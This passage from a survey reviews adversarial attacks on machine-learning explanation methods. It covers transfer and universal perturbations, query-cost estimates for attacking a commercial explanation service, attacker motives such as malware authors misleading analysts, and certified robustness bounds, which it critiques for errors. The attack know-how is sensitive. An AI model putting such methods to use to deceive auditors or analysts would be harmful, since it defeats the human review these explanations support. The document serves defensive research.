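Ivankay and colleagues also removed the search from the moment of attack. They divided the test texts into two halves and ran TextExplanationFooler on one half, for all their networks and explanation methods. For each word, they noted its most common replacement and how often the attack had made it. The result is a list that starts with the most frequently replaced words:

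| Collection | Word → replacement |
|---|---|
| AG's News | reuters → goldman; said → avowed; new → nouvelle; oil → tar |
| IMDB film reviews | movie → cinematographic; film → cine; good → decent; bad → wicked |
| MR film reviews | story → conte; comedy → humorist; triumph → victory |

To alter a new text, the attacker goes down the list and replaces each listed word that appears in the text, until the share of changed words reaches the limit. This takes no queries. Ivankay and colleagues call the list semi-universal because it is fixed, but its effect depends on the words in the text. On the second half of the texts, substitutions from the list lowered the correlation more than random substitutions did for the LSTM on two collections and for the LSTM with attention on a third.

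They conclude that such a list works without access to the target. However, they built it from attacks on all their networks, including the LSTMs on which they tested it. A stricter test would build the list from five of the networks and try it on the sixth. The results do show that the list transfers to new inputs. But its substitutions would be easy to spot, since few journalists write "nouvelle" for "new", and an attacker who sends no queries can't check whether a label has changed.

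### Three versions of one vision-language model

*Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (Babadi and Karimipour, 2026) includes a table of source networks against target networks for images. The paper studies CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text. CLIP's image encoder splits the image into patches and turns each one into a vector. The explanation map for a text such as "bench" is the cosine similarity between each patch's vector and the text's vector.

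Their attack, X-Shift, picks another text, say "ground", and changes the picture so that some patches match it better. With $s_i$ for the similarity of patch $i$ to the new text, $P$ for the number of patches and $K$ for the number of patches to highlight, the main term to minimise is

$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i\in\text{top }K}s_i+\frac{\alpha}{P-K}\sum_{i\notin\text{top }K}s_i$$

This raises the best-matching patches and lowers the rest. Three more terms keep the label unchanged, make the new text outscore other texts in each patch, and keep the map peaked. The attack is white-box on the source network because it follows the gradient through that network for hundreds of steps, although Babadi and Karimipour call it grey-box and claim that it needs no access to parameters or architecture. Only the transfer to another network tests what an attacker without access can do.

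They used three vision transformers from the CLIP family: ViT-B/16, ViT-B/32 and the larger ViT-L/14. The number at the end is the width of a patch in pixels. They measured the overlap of the highest-scored patches before and after the attack as the number in both sets divided by the number in either set. If the sets have equal size, an overlap of $J$ corresponds to a top-k intersection of $2J/(1+J)$, which gives these values:

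| Perturbation built on | Tested on ViT-L/14 | Tested on ViT-B/16 | Tested on ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

The attack displaced 27 to 39% of the top patches on the network it was made for and 8 to 26% on other networks. Rank correlations were 0.77 to 0.84 on the original network and 0.87 to 0.99 on the others, so the transferred perturbations left the order of the patches mostly intact. If noise had no effect, the attack kept between 28 and 67% of its strength after transfer. Any effect of noise would lower these shares, and Babadi and Karimipour report no noise control. For example, if noise displaced 10% of the top patches, the perturbation from ViT-L/14 would do no better than noise on ViT-B/32.

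The published overlap values probably come from a single picture. ViT-B/16 cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches, so the top quarter contains 49. If 30 of these stay in the top quarter after the perturbation, the sets before and after share 30 of 68 patches, and 30/68 is 0.4412, exactly the published value. Four other values fit the top quarter in the same way (41/87, 43/55, 52/76 and 12/14), and the remaining four are also simple fractions, such as 12/17. An average over many pictures would hardly ever produce nine such fractions. Babadi and Karimipour call the values means but don't give the number of images. Their conclusion that perturbations from ViT-B/32 transfer best therefore has little support.

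They don't report whether labels stayed the same on the target either. They report that no class probability changed by more than 0.0005, but small changes in probability are poor evidence that the label survived. In another of their experiments, standard attacks on predictions changed CLIP's label while the largest change in any probability was as low as 0.0014. CLIP's probabilities must have been almost equal across the labels. This is because the printed formula converts similarities into probabilities without first stretching their narrow range.

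Babadi and Karimipour also ran an ablation, removing parts of the attack, and the results raise a further doubt. The overlap was 0.72 without the terms that aim at the map, 0.82 with only the main map term, and 0.79 with all terms. The perturbation that wasn't aimed at the map therefore changed it the most, although they claim the opposite. Swapping the labels of the two reduced versions would put the overlaps in the expected order, but the version aimed at the new text would then have the lowest similarity to that text.

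Finally, the overlap is computed from the map for the attacker's text ("ground"), but a user who wants to know why CLIP chose "bench" would look at the map for "bench". The example pictures show that the attack can redirect the map a viewer sees on the source network. On a second network, the published overlaps are consistent with either moderate transfer or no advantage over noise.

### A concept test on three architectures

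*Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (Brown and Kvinge, 2022) transferred an attack between less similar networks, but the attack targeted TCAV rather than an explanation map. TCAV estimates how much a human concept such as "striped" matters to a class such as "zebra". The user trains a linear classifier to separate pictures of stripes from pictures of other things by their activations in a hidden layer. This gives a direction in the layer that points towards stripes. The TCAV score is the average slope of the zebra score along this direction, over all pictures that the network classifies as zebras.

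Brown and Kvinge perturbed the pictures of stripes but not those of zebras. They used 20 gradient steps to push the activations of each striped picture towards the average activation of unrelated pictures, changing each pixel value by at most 8/255. The linear classifier then learns a direction that has little to do with stripes, and the TCAV score falls.

They built these perturbations on InceptionV1, a convolutional network, and used them on MobileNetV2 and a vision transformer. The score fell significantly in all three MobileNetV2 layers that had responded to stripes, and in four of the five transformer blocks they examined, the exception being block 4. The perturbations thus transferred even from a convolutional network to a transformer.

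They ran a noise control only on InceptionV1, the source:

| InceptionV1 layer | Clean pictures | Gaussian noise | Attacks (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| mixed3a | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.17 to 0.37 |
| mixed3b | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.29 to 0.40 |
| mixed4a | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.19 to 0.35 |
| mixed4b | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.18 to 0.44 |

Noise had a large effect in one layer and little effect in the others. It might affect the other two networks more, but the effect would have to be much larger to explain the whole fall in the scores. The ranges in the last column cover attacks aimed at seven layers, so they also show transfer between layers. In mixed3a, an attack aimed at the next layer lowered the score more (to 0.17) than one aimed at mixed3a itself (to 0.29).

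An attack on TCAV is easier than an attack on a map. The network doesn't have to label the pictures of stripes, so the attacker doesn't have to keep any prediction unchanged. TCAV also pools 40 striped pictures. If each perturbation pushes the second network's activations partly in a useful direction and partly at random, the random parts will tend to cancel, which can't happen with a single perturbed photograph. The network comparison covers only stripes and zebras, and it tests the removal of a real association. Brown and Kvinge used InceptionV1 for the attack that gives the paper its title, which made corgis seem important for recognising honeycombs.

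### Networks whose output is a map

Some networks predict where people look or outline the most noticeable object in a picture. The maps they output are predictions, not explanations, but experiments on them show whether a perturbation that changes one network's map also changes another's.

Attacks built on one network mostly don't transfer to another. *Salient Object Detection in the Deep Learning Era* (2019), a survey, tests this on three object-outlining networks called SRM, DGRL and PiCANet. A gradient-based attack severely damaged the output of the network it was built on but did much less harm to the other two. The survey suggests a possible reason, which is that the gradients of different networks point in perpendicular directions. It also warns that an attacker might improve transfer by building the perturbation on several networks at once. An attacker could try the same method on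 explanation maps.

*Adversarial Attacks against Deep Saliency Models* (2019) reports equally weak transfer between networks that predict gaze, where perturbations from other networks reduced performance only slightly. One of its controls, which would suit explanation maps well, shuffled the rows or columns of a perturbation. This keeps all the values, and therefore the size, but destroys the pattern. The shuffled perturbation failed, so the attack's effect depended on the pattern. Shuffling also avoids a problem with Gaussian noise, whose values can be distributed differently from those of an attack.

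These results suggest caution, but they don't settle the question for explanation maps. In many methods, an explanation map consists of derivatives, which can differ more between two networks than their outputs do, as the theory section explained. But explanation maps also seem easier to disturb with noise than these predicted maps, so a transferred perturbation could change them considerably just by acting as noise.

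### One perturbation for many images

Universal perturbations help an attacker who doesn't know the input in advance. *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Susceptible to Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Ehsani Oskouie and Farnia, 2022) gives two ways to build them for gradient and integrated gradients maps. UPI-Grad goes through training images in small batches, moves one shared perturbation in the direction that changes the batch's maps most, and shortens it whenever it exceeds the size limit. UPI-PCA finds the direction that changes the map for each image, then finds the single direction that these have most in common.

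Both methods use the gradients of the network under attack. The next table shows their effect on the gradient maps of two networks for new pictures from Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The change is the length of the difference between two maps divided by the length of the original. The share of pictures whose label changed is in brackets.

| Perturbation | VGG-16 | MobileNet |
|---|---|---|
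| One random pattern | 0.407 (1.2%) | 0.665 (3.9%) |
| Universal, aimed at predictions | 0.540 | 0.699 |
| UPI-PCA | 0.550 (5.6%) | 0.681 (5.0%) |
| UPI-Grad | 0.598 (5.3%) | 0.719 (10.3%) |
| Made for each image | 0.777 (76.6%) | 0.783 (92.6%) |

The formula that measures transfer between networks can also measure transfer between inputs. UPI-Grad kept 52% of the per-image attack's advantage over noise on VGG-16 and 46% on MobileNet. These shares probably understate the transfer, because the per-image attack changed most of the labels. It would therefore fail as an attack on the map alone, and a version that kept the labels would probably change the maps less. MobileNet again shows why the noise control is necessary, since a change of 0.719 there is only slightly larger than the 0.665 produced by a random pattern.

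In an appendix on the "transferability" of these perturbations, Ehsani Oskouie and Farnia calculated the correlations between them and found, for example, that the perturbations for integrated gradients resembled those for gradient maps. They didn't apply a perturbation from VGG-16 to MobileNet or the reverse.

Correlation between the perturbations found on the substitute and the target is a poor replacement for testing the substitute's perturbation on the target. If the target's map is equally sensitive in two perpendicular directions, the search on the target might settle on one and the search on the substitute on the other. The two perturbations would then have zero correlation but the same effect on the target. A high correlation would be better evidence of transfer, since nearly identical perturbations must have nearly identical effects, but someone would still have to check the labels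 on the target.

Universal perturbations designed to change predictions altered the maps on VGG-16 almost as much as UPI-PCA did. An attacker could therefore take one that is known to transfer between classifiers and use it against their maps. But these perturbations are meant to change labels, and the figures for label changes don't include them. The attacker would have to find the images whose labels stayed the same.

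### From one explanation method to another

An attacker may know the network, perhaps because it is public, but not how its owner computes the explanation map. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) tests whether an attack on one type of map also changes others, using 200 ImageNet images and one ResNet50. An attack on the gradient map that changed each pixel value by at most 4 steps also changed the integrated gradients map. It had less effect on SmoothGrad and on a similar method that averages gradients over inputs near the image.

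This order makes sense. The path used by integrated gradients ends at the perturbed image, so it includes the slopes that the attack distorted. SmoothGrad averages over noisy copies that lie in all directions, so a distortion confined to a small neighbourhood is more likely to disappear.

Zhang and others (2018, not the Zhang and colleagues of the theory section) were more sceptical, concluding that attacks do not carry over well between explanation methods. *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability* (2019) and *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations* (2020) both base a defence on this finding. If an attack fools only one method at a time, the owner can average several methods' maps. With four maps that each add up to 1, an attack that moves only one of them changes the average by a quarter of that map's L1 change. If an attack moves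 all four in the same way, averaging doesn't help.

The two findings are compatible if transfer depends on how similar the methods are. A defender who averages gradient maps with integrated gradients would then gain less than one who combines methods that work differently. Some evidence also points to transfer between very different methods. In the text experiments, substitutions made to change attention weights also affected integrated gradients. Brown and Kvinge found that their perturbed pictures of stripes also distorted the output of a second concept-based method, which draws an image of what a neuron responds to. The drawings differed from the normal ones by about 1.4 in visual distance, while two normal runs differed by 0.26. But noise on the concept pictures also affected the drawings.

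Babadi and Karimipour tested perturbations made for CLIP's similarity map on three other explanation methods, including RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records the effect on the score. In their examples, the maps from all three methods changed. But they present only pictures for this comparison, and they say these methods give diffuse maps of CLIP even without an attack, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from the perturbation.

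### Attacks that change the label and keep the map

Work on joint universal perturbations (2024) looks for one perturbation that gives many images a wrong label and a familiar explanation map. The second *SAFARI* search looks for the same effect in a single image. Abdukhamidov and others (2023) pursue a similar goal against a hidden target, starting from a substitute model and then refining the perturbation with queries.

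If such an attack can control the map of a hidden network, its substitute or its queries must have provided some information about that map. That is relevant to an attacker who wants to change the map. Here, however, the map should look normal, so an attack that changes the label but has little effect on the map counts as a success. The change of label may well be the easiest part to transfer, and robustness of predictions is a poor guide to robustness of maps. Pesce and colleagues found that their attack changed ViT-B16's predictions less than ResNet-18's, but changed ViT-B16's maps more.

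Refinement by queries also means that the final perturbation is no longer a pure transfer attack. It may still be the most practical plan for someone with a few thousand queries. By the theory section's formula for directions estimated from queries, a substitute whose direction has a cosine of $c$ with the true one saves

$$n=\frac{c^2}{1-c^2}\,d$$

queries. For a 224 by 224 colour image, a cosine of only 0.1 is worth about 1,500 queries, and a cosine of 0.3 about 15,000. A substitute that is far too inaccurate for a good transfer attack could thus still give a query attack a useful start.

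### The evidence by type of transfer

None of these experiments takes a perturbation built to manipulate gradient maps on one ordinary image classifier, such as VGG16, and tests it on another, such as ResNet-18, with both a noise control and a check of the target network's labels. The table therefore combines results from different kinds of explanation.

| Type of transfer | Evidence for | Evidence against, or limits |
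|---|---|---|
| Another network, text | Ivankay and colleagues: better than random substitutions, including from BERT to a CNN | Well below attacks made for the target; no label counts on the target |
| Another network, image maps | Babadi and Karimipour: 8 to 26% of top patches displaced on other CLIP models | Probably one image; no noise control; one family of models |
| Another network, concept scores | Brown and Kvinge: InceptionV1 to MobileNetV2 and a vision transformer | Exception at block 4; one concept and class; no label to preserve; noise control only on the source |
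| Another network, predicted maps | Slight effects on other networks | *Salient Object Detection in the Deep Learning Era* and *Adversarial Attacks against Deep Saliency Models*: weak transfer, though these are not explanation maps |
| Another explanation method | *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*: gradient to integrated gradients on ResNet50 | Weaker against SmoothGrad; Zhang and others (2018) found limited transfer |
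| Another input | Ehsani Oskouie and Farnia: about half of the advantage over noise kept on new images; the word lists of Ivankay and colleagues | Built with the target's own gradients or with attacks on the target |
| Another layer | Brown and Kvinge: attacks on one InceptionV1 layer lowered scores in others | Same network; concept scores only |
| Changed label, plausible map | Abdukhamidov and others (2023): a substitute model as a starting point | Queries refine the result; the goal is to keep the map, not to move it |

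## Studies in applied settings and the access that deployed services give

Most of the experiments so far used photographs or film reviews, where nobody has much to gain from a misleading map. In computer security, an attacker who writes a malicious file controls the input and can benefit from a misleading map, because an analyst may rely on the explanation to decide whether an alarm is genuine. The inputs are usually tables, so the map has one score per column.

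### Security classifiers

Kuppa and Le-Khac (2020), in *Black Box Attacks on Explainable Artificial Intelligence(XAI) methods in Cyber Security*, designed a black-box attack on gradient-based explanation methods two years before AttaXAI. They tested it on three security-related datasets and models, and report that it could mislead the classifier and the explanation together, or mislead only the explanation while leaving the classifier's output unchanged.

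Tabular data suits a query attack because each record has few inputs. With 400 queries, the theory section's formula gives a cosine of 0.95 between the estimated and true directions for a record with 40 columns, but 0.05 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.

Many features in security data are binary, such as whether an Android app requests a certain permission. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (2019) notes that such a feature can't change by an imperceptible amount, as a pixel can. It concludes that explanation methods are vulnerable, but that their robustness in this field is hard to assess. Binary features may not hinder an attacker, though. If 100 features can be added to a file without breaking it, an attacker can try all 100 single additions and all 4,950 pairs with 5,050 queries and no gradients.

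Some common security classifiers have no useful gradients. Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, study random forests and XGBoost, which combine many decision trees, on four datasets of phishing addresses and network traffic. Three of their five attacks are black-box methods that work on these models. They also measure how far the attacks shift scores from TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for decision trees. Here too, a shift is evidence of manipulation only for records that keep their predicted label.

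### Explanations in words

In a 2023 workshop paper, *Black-Box Attacks on Image Activity Prediction and Its Natural Language Explanations*, Baia, Poggioni and Cavallaro attacked NLX-GPT, a model that names the activity in a photograph and gives a written reason for its answer. The model also returns a map of the image regions that received the most attention inside the network. The attacker sees these outputs but no class scores, gradients or weights.

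The attack edits colours instead of adding fine noise. One version randomly recolours parts of the picture, except people, without changing the lightness, and makes at most 1,000 attempts per picture. Another applies photo filters that change properties such as contrast, saturation and sharpness, to the whole picture or to selected areas. To compare the new explanation with the old one, the attacker turns both sentences into vectors and rescales their cosine similarity to run from 0 to 1. Two sentences about a man with a backpack on a bridge score 0.97, while one of them scores 0.69 against a sentence about a man in a field with a frisbee.

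Eleven people rated pairs of explanations for similarity, and Baia and colleagues used the ratings to set a threshold of 0.85. An explanation counts as changed if its similarity to the original is lower. They attacked the 1,829 test photographs whose activity NLX-GPT had named correctly, with these success rates:

| Edit | Same activity, changed explanation | Changed activity, similar explanation |
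|---|---|---|
| Random recolouring | 73.8% | 64.6% |
| Filters, whole picture | 77.5% | 63.1% |
| Filters, selected areas | 67.5% | 51.3% |
| Filters, whole picture, also kept close to the original | 49.5% | 47.6% |
| Filters, selected areas, also kept close to the original | 51.8% | 43.5% |

Random recolouring did almost as well as the best filters, so the attacker did not need to estimate a direction. The returned map did not help much either. The attacker used it to choose which areas to edit, but when closeness was not required, these attacks did worse than edits to the whole picture. Baia and colleagues suspect that this is because the maps are noisy and inaccurate, though the edited areas were also smaller.

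The returned sentences were more useful. When the attacker chose filters only for changing the activity, the explanation stayed similar in just 23% of the pictures. Taking the explanation into account as well raised this to 63%. Baia and colleagues report no such control for the attack that keeps the activity, which more closely resembles map manipulation.

A changed sentence may also be a good explanation, since a photograph can have several correct ones. The dataset has three human explanations for each photograph, and comparing them with each other would show how often two human explanations fall below the 0.85 similarity threshold. The threshold also favors the attacker, because raters typically called pairs just below it "somehow similar". An edit can also make the original explanation false. If the explanation mentions green grass and the edit turns the grass brown, the model should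 give a different explanation.

Baia and colleagues left a test with human viewers for later, so it is unclear whether people would notice the edits. An automatic quality score fell only from about 0.70 to between 0.65 and 0.68. They also set no condition on the visual map, so the success rates don't measure changes in maps. However, they observed that edits to selected areas altered the model's attention more than recolouring did.

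The experiment is still relevant to maps because it implies that replacing gradient maps with written reasons would not remove the problem. A written reason isn't a derivative of the network's score, so the argument from curvature doesn't apply to it, yet trial and error could still change it independently of the prediction.

### What a commercial service returns

An outsider can run such a search on a commercial system only if the system returns explanations. Google Cloud's *Introduction to Vertex Explainable AI* describes a service that does. A request for an explanation returns the prediction together with a score for each feature or, for images, an overlay that marks the important pixels or regions. The service offers three methods:

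- *Sampled Shapley* approximates Shapley values by adding the features in different orders. It works with any model, including decision trees. A code example from Google Cloud sets the number of sampled orders to 20.
- *Integrated gradients* need a differentiable model, such as a neural network.
- *XRAI* computes integrated gradients from a black and a white baseline, divides the picture into small regions and ranks the regions by their scores.

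AttaXAI's experiments covered none of these three. Like LIME, XRAI should resist fine noise better than a pixel map. But XRAI draws its regions from the image alone, so an attacker could work out, without querying the service, how an edit would move their outlines. Google Cloud warns customers that feature attributions are vulnerable to adversarial attacks, much as predictions are.

The access goes first to the customer who deploys the model. That customer has to configure explanations when uploading or registering their own model. A bank could request a map for every loan application, keep the maps for its staff and send applicants only the decision. Applicants therefore may not have the access AttaXAI needs, even when the bank uses such a service.

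Google Cloud deprecated Vertex Explainable AI on March 16, 2026, and plans to shut it down a year later. The company suggests the open-source libraries for SHAP and LIME as alternatives. Customers who follow that advice will compute their own maps and decide who sees them. An outsider who receives only scores could still run LIME, but would need many more queries. At 1,000 altered copies per map, the 50,000 maps of an AttaXAI attack would take 50 million queries.

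### The price of 50,000 maps

Google charges for these explanations by the hour of machine time, at the same rate as for predictions. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform pricing* (Agent Platform is the new name for the product family that includes Vertex AI) lists $0.219 an hour for a basic machine called n1-standard-4. An image classifier built with AutoML, Google's automated training service, costs $1.375 an hour. If one map takes $t$ seconds and the machine computes one at a time, the attack lasts

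$$\frac{50{,}000\,t}{3{,}600}\approx 13.9\,t\ \text{hours}$$

The rest depends on $t$, so the table gives three assumed values:

| Assumed time per map | Total time | Cost, n1-standard-4 | Cost, AutoML image classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 1.4 hours | $0.30 | $1.91 |
| 1 second | 13.9 hours | $3.04 | $19.10 |
| 10 seconds | 5.8 days | $30.42 | $190.97 |

Ten seconds per map is a reasonable assumption, because integrated gradients with 50 steps take 50 forward and backward passes through the network, which is slow on a machine with four virtual processors and no graphics card. A second machine would halve the time at roughly the same cost, because the trial images within one round of AttaXAI don't depend on each other. At one second per map, an attack with 1,000 trials, like the random recolouring, would take 17 minutes and cost $0.06.

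Google bills the customer who deployed the model, even for hours when the machine is idle. An outsider who attacks the model through a free public interface would therefore do so at the customer's expense.

The cost would therefore do little to stop anyone who already receives maps. Limiting the number of requests would do more. If a customer allowed each user 1,000 maps a day, the attack would take 50 days. The customer could also check for signs of the attack, since few legitimate users send 50,000 nearly identical pictures.

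### Who could gain from an altered map

An attacker can benefit from an altered map only if they have some control over the input and someone else sees the map and acts on it. Often only one of these conditions holds. A loan applicant fills in the form but may never receive a map. If the bank refuses the loan, changing the map without changing the decision doesn't help the applicant. A patient rarely has a reason to mislead their own doctor.

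The malware author has a better motive. If a classifier correctly flags a file but the map points to harmless features such as the file's size, the analyst may dismiss the alarm as a mistake. The malware author doesn't see the analyst's screen, but might buy the same product and study its explanations. A clinic that sends scans to an insurer could be in a similar position if the insurer's reviewer uses a map to check whether a treatment was necessary.

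How an attacker obtains explanations matters as much as whether the model produces any. In their review of privacy attacks, Oksuz and colleagues record this "acquisition path" for each study. Recording it would also help research on map manipulation.

An auditor usually sees explanations for inputs that someone else wrote. The likely attacker here is the model's owner, who would find it more practical to change the model once than to alter every input. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built classifiers that decide by race on real data but not on the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP generate, so the explanations look harmless. They tested this on several real datasets, including COMPAS, which holds records of criminal defendants.

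### Incidents and human readers

The manipulated maps described so far all come from experiments, and the medical literature adds only hypothetical incidents. *Adversarial Examples on XAI-Enabled DT for Smart Healthcare Systems*, which concerns digital twins (virtual copies of patients or equipment), describes a scenario in which an attacker changes explanations without affecting predictions and so leads someone to a wrong decision. Williams and colleagues tested their circles on medical images, but a successful test on images does not show that a doctor would be misled.

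A lack of reported incidents would be weak evidence that maps are rarely manipulated. The victim sees a correct label and a single map, with no original for comparison. Even a suspicious map could have an innocent explanation, because noise and LIME's own sampling also change maps. A company that discovered an attack might not publish it. If each attack independently had a 1% chance of becoming public, there would be a 37% chance that none of 100 attacks became public.

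The other gap is whether manipulated explanations change human readers' decisions. A top-k intersection of 0.3 matters in a hospital only if it changes what the doctor does. Baia and colleagues asked people whether two sentences were similar, and Kamath and colleagues asked people in their flower survey whether two maps were similar. Neither group asked anyone to use an explanation to make a decision, and a reader can notice that two maps differ without changing their mind about the case.

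A more useful experiment would give doctors the same cases and correct predictions, but divide the doctors into four groups: no map, the original map, a map produced after adding random noise, and a manipulated map. Researchers would record the doctors' diagnoses, their confidence and whether they suspected anything. If the groups with no map and the original map made similar decisions, the doctors might be ignoring the maps. If the noise and manipulated-map groups made similar decisions, the attack would have gained nothing over noise, however large the numerical difference between their maps. For the biopsy that Ghorbani and colleagues had in mind, researchers could also ask each doctor to mark where the needle should go.

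## Proven limits on how far a map can move

A proven bound on how far an explanation map can move holds for every perturbation up to a given size, however the attacker found it. A single proof would therefore cover random noise, query attacks, transfer attacks and even white-box attacks, whereas an experiment can show only that the particular attacks it tested failed.

Such a bound also limits targeted manipulation. Suppose a proof guarantees a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 between the original map and any perturbed one, so the angle between them is at most 37°. A target map that highlights entirely different pixels is at 90° to the original. The perturbed map is therefore at least 53° from the target, and their cosine similarity is at most 0.6.

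Most of these guarantees measure a perturbation by its Euclidean length $\|\delta\|$, the square root of the sum of squared changes. In a 224 by 224 colour image with values from 0 to 1, changing every value by 8/255 gives a perturbation of length $388\times8/255\approx12.2$.

### Averaging the map over a ball

Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, replace the map $h(x)$ with its average $\bar h(x)$ over random points in a ball of radius $r$ around the input. The ball moves with the input, so only points outside the overlap of the old and new balls can make the two averages differ.

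The theorem assumes that no map is longer than some constant $M$. It requires nothing else of the network, so it applies to ReLU networks too. If $V_S$ is the volume of one ball and $V_U$ is the volume that lies in exactly one of the two, the averages differ by at most $a=M\,V_U/V_S$. Wang and Kong conclude that

$$\cos\big(\bar h(x),\bar h(x+\delta)\big)\ge\frac{\|\bar h(x)\|}{\sqrt{\|\bar h(x)\|^2+a^2}}$$

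This last step contains an error, because it assumes that the worst change is perpendicular to the map. Take a map $(1,0)$ and $a=0.75$. A perpendicular change gives $(1,\,0.75)$, with a cosine similarity of 0.8. A change of the same length that points partly backwards gives $(0.44,\,0.50)$, with a similarity of 0.66. The correct bound is

$$\sqrt{1-a^2/\|\bar h(x)\|^2}\quad\text{for } a<\|\bar h(x)\|$$

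For larger $a$ there is no guarantee, because the change could cancel the map completely. A published guarantee of 0.8 should therefore be 0.66, and one below 0.71 guarantees nothing. The lower bounds that Wang and Kong list for fixed perturbation sizes are all below 0.71, ranging from 0.30 to 0.64 on MNIST and from 0.17 to 0.30 on ImageNet.

They also calculate the largest perturbation that keeps the similarity above a chosen threshold. The second problem is that these sizes can require an impossibly long average map. For MNIST, with $r=3.5$ and a threshold of 0.8, they calculate a length of 0.433. In 784 dimensions, two balls with centers that far apart share only about 8% of their volume, so $a$ is $1.83M$. Even the uncorrected formula would then require an average map 2.4 times as long as $M$, but an average can't be longer than the longest map in it.

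The guarantee is strongest when the average map has length $M$. The corrected formula then guarantees 0.8 as long as the balls share at least 70% of their volume, which limits the perturbation's length to about $0.77\,r/\sqrt d$. The table compares this limit with the published perturbation sizes for ordinarily trained networks.

| Data | Published size for a similarity of 0.8 | Ceiling after correction, $r=0.5$ to $3.5$ |
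|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.045 to 0.433 | 0.014 to 0.096 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.013 to 0.287 | 0.007 to 0.049 |
| ImageNet | 0.013 | 0.001 to 0.007 |

On ImageNet, a length of 0.007 is enough to change three colour values by one step each.

Wang and Kong also attacked each test image 20 times, and none of the 200,000 altered images in each MNIST setting violated the published bound. These tests can't repair the proof, but they suggest that smoothed maps are more stable in practice than the proof establishes. Smoothing requires considerable computation, using 100,000 random points per image by default.

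### Estimating the worst direction

In an earlier paper, *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations*, Wang and Kong (2023) bound the change in the unsmoothed map by $\xi_{max}\|\delta\|$. Here $\xi_{max}$ is the largest factor by which the map's derivative matrix can stretch a perturbation. For the gradient map, it is the largest curvature from the theory section. (This paper also contains the correct formula for turning a distance into a cosine.)

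The bound assumes that the map changes linearly near the input, and Wang and Kong replace ReLU with softplus to compute it. In their tests with perturbations of length 0.05 to 0.1, up to 6.2% of the attacked maps fell outside the bound. They then enlarged the bound by a factor measured along the worst direction, and the enlarged bound held for every attacked map. It isn't proven for other directions, though, because they measured the factor along only one.

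Requiring the label to stay the same doesn't lower this bound. The worst perturbation changes the map by the same amount when its sign is flipped, and at most one of the two perturbations can push the predicted class's score below the runner-up's.

A second bound applies when the change per pixel is limited. On CIFAR-10, with networks trained to resist attacks and a limit of 10% of the brightness range, integrated gradients maps could turn by at most 35° to 45°, depending on the network. Actual attacks turned them by 22° to 31° on average. The 10% limit is about three times the usual 8 steps, so the bound covers the sizes used in attacks, but only as an estimate and only for small images and specially trained networks.

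### Methods that remove features

SHAP, RISE and occlusion hide parts of the input instead of using derivatives. For such methods, *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) proves a bound on how far the map can move. The bound depends on $L$, the most the model's output can change per unit of change in the input.

A perturbation $\delta$ changes the output for each partly hidden version of the image by at most $L\|\delta\|$. A Shapley value is a weighted average of differences between two such outputs, so it changes by at most $2L\|\delta\|$. For a map $\phi$ of $d$ scores, this gives

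$$\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)\|\le 2\sqrt d\,L\,\|\delta\|$$

The bound is the same for occlusion and half as large for RISE. For LIME, it depends on the settings. The bound is larger if the method fills hidden parts with values that fit the visible ones instead of with a fixed baseline.

This approach needs no smoothing and loses no detail in the map, but the owner has to know $L$, which is hard to compute for realistic networks. The bound is also often uninformative. If the output is a probability, every score lies between −1 and 1, so the map already can't change by more than $2\sqrt d$. The theorem gives a tighter limit only if $L\|\delta\|<1$, which means the perturbation is too small to move the probability from 0 to 1. For a perturbation of length 12.2, $L$ would have to be below 0.08. Networks whose labels flip under small perturbations are unlikely to meet this condition.

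Lin and colleagues call their bounds conservative. They also found that weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, made Shapley maps more stable on MNIST and wine-quality data. A model's owner can therefore use the theorem to guide training even where it gives no useful guarantee.

### Certifying single pixels

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, give up exact scores in return for a guarantee about individual pixels. Their procedure has three steps:

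1. Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma=0.15$ to the image 100 times and compute a map for each noisy copy.
2. In each map, mark the highest-scored $K$% of pixels as important and the rest as unimportant.
3. Certify a pixel if it falls in the same class with a probability above 75%, and leave it undecided otherwise. A statistical test allows for the limited number of copies.

The guarantee covers perturbations up to a length of

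$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(0.75)=0.15\times0.674\approx0.10$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With stronger noise, they reach 0.22.

Anani and colleagues state that certified pixels keep their class under any such perturbation. The calculation supports a slightly weaker claim, that the class keeps its majority among the noisy copies. A pixel that is important in 80% of the copies can fall to 57% after a perturbation of length 0.10, which would make it undecided. An attacker may therefore be able to make certified pixels undecided, but can't turn a certified important pixel into a certified unimportant one. The attacker can still change pixels that were undecided from the start without any limit.

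The procedure works with any explanation method because it uses only the finished maps. It needs 100 maps per image, and in the paper's setup each RISE map requires running the network on 6,000 masked copies of the image, so certifying one RISE map takes 600,000 runs. The result also loses some detail, since with $K=50$ the brightest pixel and one just above the median look the same. Repeating the classification for several values of $K$ restores a rough ranking.

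### Guarantees about the prediction

Some certificates for "stable" explanations apply to the model's prediction rather than to how far the map can move. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (2023) treats an explanation as a set of selected features and defines it as stable if the model still makes the same prediction after a few more features are revealed. The proof applies to a smoothed model that averages its predictions over randomly masked inputs.

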